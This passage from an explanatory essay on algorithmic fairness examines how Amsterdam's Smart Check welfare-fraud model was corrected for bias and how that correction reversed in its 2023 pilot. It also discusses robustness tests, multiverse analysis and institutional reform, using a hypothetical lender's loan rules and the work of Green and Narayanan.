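| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model is harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second measure across groups because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth as too focused on the model's efficiency.

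The city stated this value judgement and gave reasons for it, but its measure can equalise the burden on groups while leaving innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones needed investigating, according to the labels. If the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the groups would have been equal by its measure. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

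The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

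To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications labelled as needing investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other applications. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register of Dutch government algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

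As a side effect, the correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In spring and summer 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. That November the city ended the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

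Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations rose and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, states that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the journalists relied on totals supplied by the city, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

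The new bias may also be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be very unlikely by chance. Without the numbers for each group, the reversal is a good reason for concern but weak evidence about what the model would have done over several years.

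Several assumptions could explain the failure:

- **The labels were sound.** The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Past investigators' biases could have entered the model this way, but nobody has shown that they caused the reversal.
- **Past investigations resembled new applications.** More than half of the training cases needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, and a higher cut-off could have fixed it.
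- **The correction would last.** The developers balanced the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and the balance did not hold in 2023.
- **Nationality was the disparity to correct.** The developers did not try to correct any other, and the gap for parents widened.

The effect on parents fits the definition of emergent unfairness above better than the pilot's reversal does. The city's stated fairness measure improved for the groups it was trying to protect, while a group it had not considered faced a larger disparity. The reversal does not meet the definition, because in that case the city's own measure got worse. The clearest failure there was the factual assumption that the correction would last.

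Stating assumptions also did not resolve the most basic disagreement, which was over whether to profile applicants at all. In 2022 an advisory council that included welfare recipients asked the city to stop. It argued that running everyone's data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued. Equalising errors between groups could not have answered the council's objection.

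### Varying the assumptions

Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers write down their normative assumptions, with help from social scientists if necessary. Cooper adds that even an incomplete list would help. Researchers should then change the assumptions one at a time and see whether the recommendation changes, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. The idea comes from the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote in 1983 that an inference is fragile if "it can be reversed by minor changes in assumptions".

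The table applies this test to four of the lender's rules and ranks them from 1 (best) to 4. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the labels are correct and both kinds of error count equally. The "biased records" contain the 14 wrong labels.

| What the lender compares | Approve the top two bands | Also approve 40 low-band applicants in B | Refuse 160 middle-band applicants in A | Refuse B's middle band |
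|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct labels | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy, biased records | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error cost, if a false denial is ten times as bad | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Error cost, if a false approval is four times as bad | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gap in approval rates | 3 | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Gap among repayers, with either set of labels | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Approval rate of the worse-off group | 2= | 1 | 2= | 4 |
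| Change in B's credit scores | 2= | 4 | 2= | 1 |

Every rule comes first, or ties for first, at least once, so the lender cannot call any of them best without saying what it values. Some narrower conclusions are more robust. For example, the rules rank in the same order by the gap among repayers with either set of labels, although the size of the gaps changes.

The choice between the two ways of reaching equal approval rates does not depend on the labels either, because both rules approve B's middle band and errors in its records affect them equally. Approving more people in B does less total harm as long as a false approval is no more than about 1.08 times as bad as a false denial. A lender choosing between these two rules should therefore decide how bad a false approval is compared with a false denial before it pays for an audit.

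Whether the lender should approve B's middle band depends on both the labels and how bad each kind of error is. With correct labels, approving the band is better if a false approval is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false denial, but the biased records lower that threshold to two-thirds. If a false approval is less than two-thirds as bad, the lender should approve the band whichever labels are right, and if it is more than 1.5 times as bad, the lender should refuse it. An audit could change the decision only between those values.

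Robustness does not make a moral conclusion true. Someone with good reasons to think that fairness requires equal approval rates need not give up that view because a different rule does better on another measure. Counting the measures on which each rule does best does not settle which rule is fair either, since a developer could add three more measures that give the same result. Leamer recognised that researchers have to decide which alternative assumptions are worth reporting, and that decision also involves judgement.

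### Testing every combination

Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern adapt multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, to fairness research. The developer lists the reasonable options for every choice in building and evaluating a model, runs every combination, and records the accuracy and fairness of each. In their test on predicting public health insurance coverage, the same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated. A dishonest developer could report the most flattering score, but publishing the results for every combination would make that harder.

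In a small example, a lender chooses among the four loan rules under each of 24 combinations of the two sets of labels, three error weightings and four fairness requirements. The weightings treat a false denial as ten times as bad as a false approval, both errors as equally bad, or a false approval as four times as bad as a false denial. The fairness requirements are none, a gap in approval rates between groups of at most 10 points, a gap in approval rates among repayers of at most 10 points, or an approval rate of at least 70% in each group. In each combination, the lender picks the rule with the lowest weighted error total among those that meet the requirement.

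If a false denial is ten times as bad as a false approval, approving 40 low-band applicants in B is the best rule in all eight combinations of labels and fairness requirement, so neither choice affects the result. If a false approval is four times as bad as a false denial, refusing 160 people in A is best in six combinations. It would also be best in the other two, but the 70% minimum rules it out. If the two errors are equally bad, three different rules are each best in at least one combination. Switching between the two sets of labels changes the best rule in only two of 12 comparisons, both where the errors are equally bad.

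The results depend on which options the lender includes, because a multiverse analysis cannot identify a good option that its designers left out. The four rules omit two such options. Approving everyone would do less total harm than any of the four at the most lenient cost ratio, and approving only the high band would do less than any of them at the strictest.

### Changing more than the model

Green argues that fairness research leaves out many of the best options because it examines only the moment of decision. Suppose a court had a risk score that predicted reoffending perfectly. The score would be calibrated and have equal error rates, but if Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate, the court would still jail a larger share of them. Green attributes their higher risk to past and present discrimination and objects that the score would make the resulting punishment look fair.

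Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has two parts. The first is to reduce inequality before the decision, which in college admissions means giving Black and white children more equal schooling. The second is to reduce the harm of an unfavourable decision, for example by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Green presents these reforms as a way to escape the conflict between fairness measures. When base rates are equal, an imperfect model can satisfy the conflicting measures together, but it may still fail to. For example, hypothetical group C has the same base rate as group A, yet the lender's rule gives them false positive rates 36 percentage points apart. Reducing the harm of refusal makes the conflict matter less but does not remove it.

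*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further, arguing that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the people who run it, and not of an algorithm. In Kentucky, for instance, introducing a risk score helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Testing the score alone would not have revealed this disparity.

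A model can also pass a bias audit and still be useless. Narayanan describes a video tool for assessing job applicants that gave much higher scores to the same recording after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Equal average scores for men and women would not make such a tool a fair way to choose employees.

These examples show that a model's statistics alone cannot establish that decisions are fair, but "category error" is too strong if it means that the statistics are irrelevant. Obermeyer and colleagues used statistics to expose the bias in the health-care score. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, Narayanan accepts fairness measures as warnings and objects only to treating them as constraints that a model must satisfy.

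Reforming institutions also takes time, and meanwhile someone has to decide who gets a transplant, a loan or a place in a programme. Green quotes defenders of explicit trade-offs, who say algorithms can "precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". Without this calculation, officials still favour some people over others, but it is harder to see how. When Amsterdam abandoned its model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Narayanan also grants that there is often no neutral way to allocate scarce resources and that organisations using algorithms must make their values explicit.

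Stating values in advance can be difficult. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and discover what they prefer only by choosing between specific policies. This is a problem for Cooper's advice if that advice means writing a list of principles before building anything, but less of a problem for the robustness test, which compares specific rules. A lender may not know how much worse a default is than a refusal until it sees that the answer determines whether 160 people in A lose their loans.

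The comparison can also include Green's kind of reform. Narayanan cites research showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to predict who needs help most. An Amsterdam council member asked whether the city could have used Smart Check's budget to hire staff for personal contact with residents. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the model, asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.
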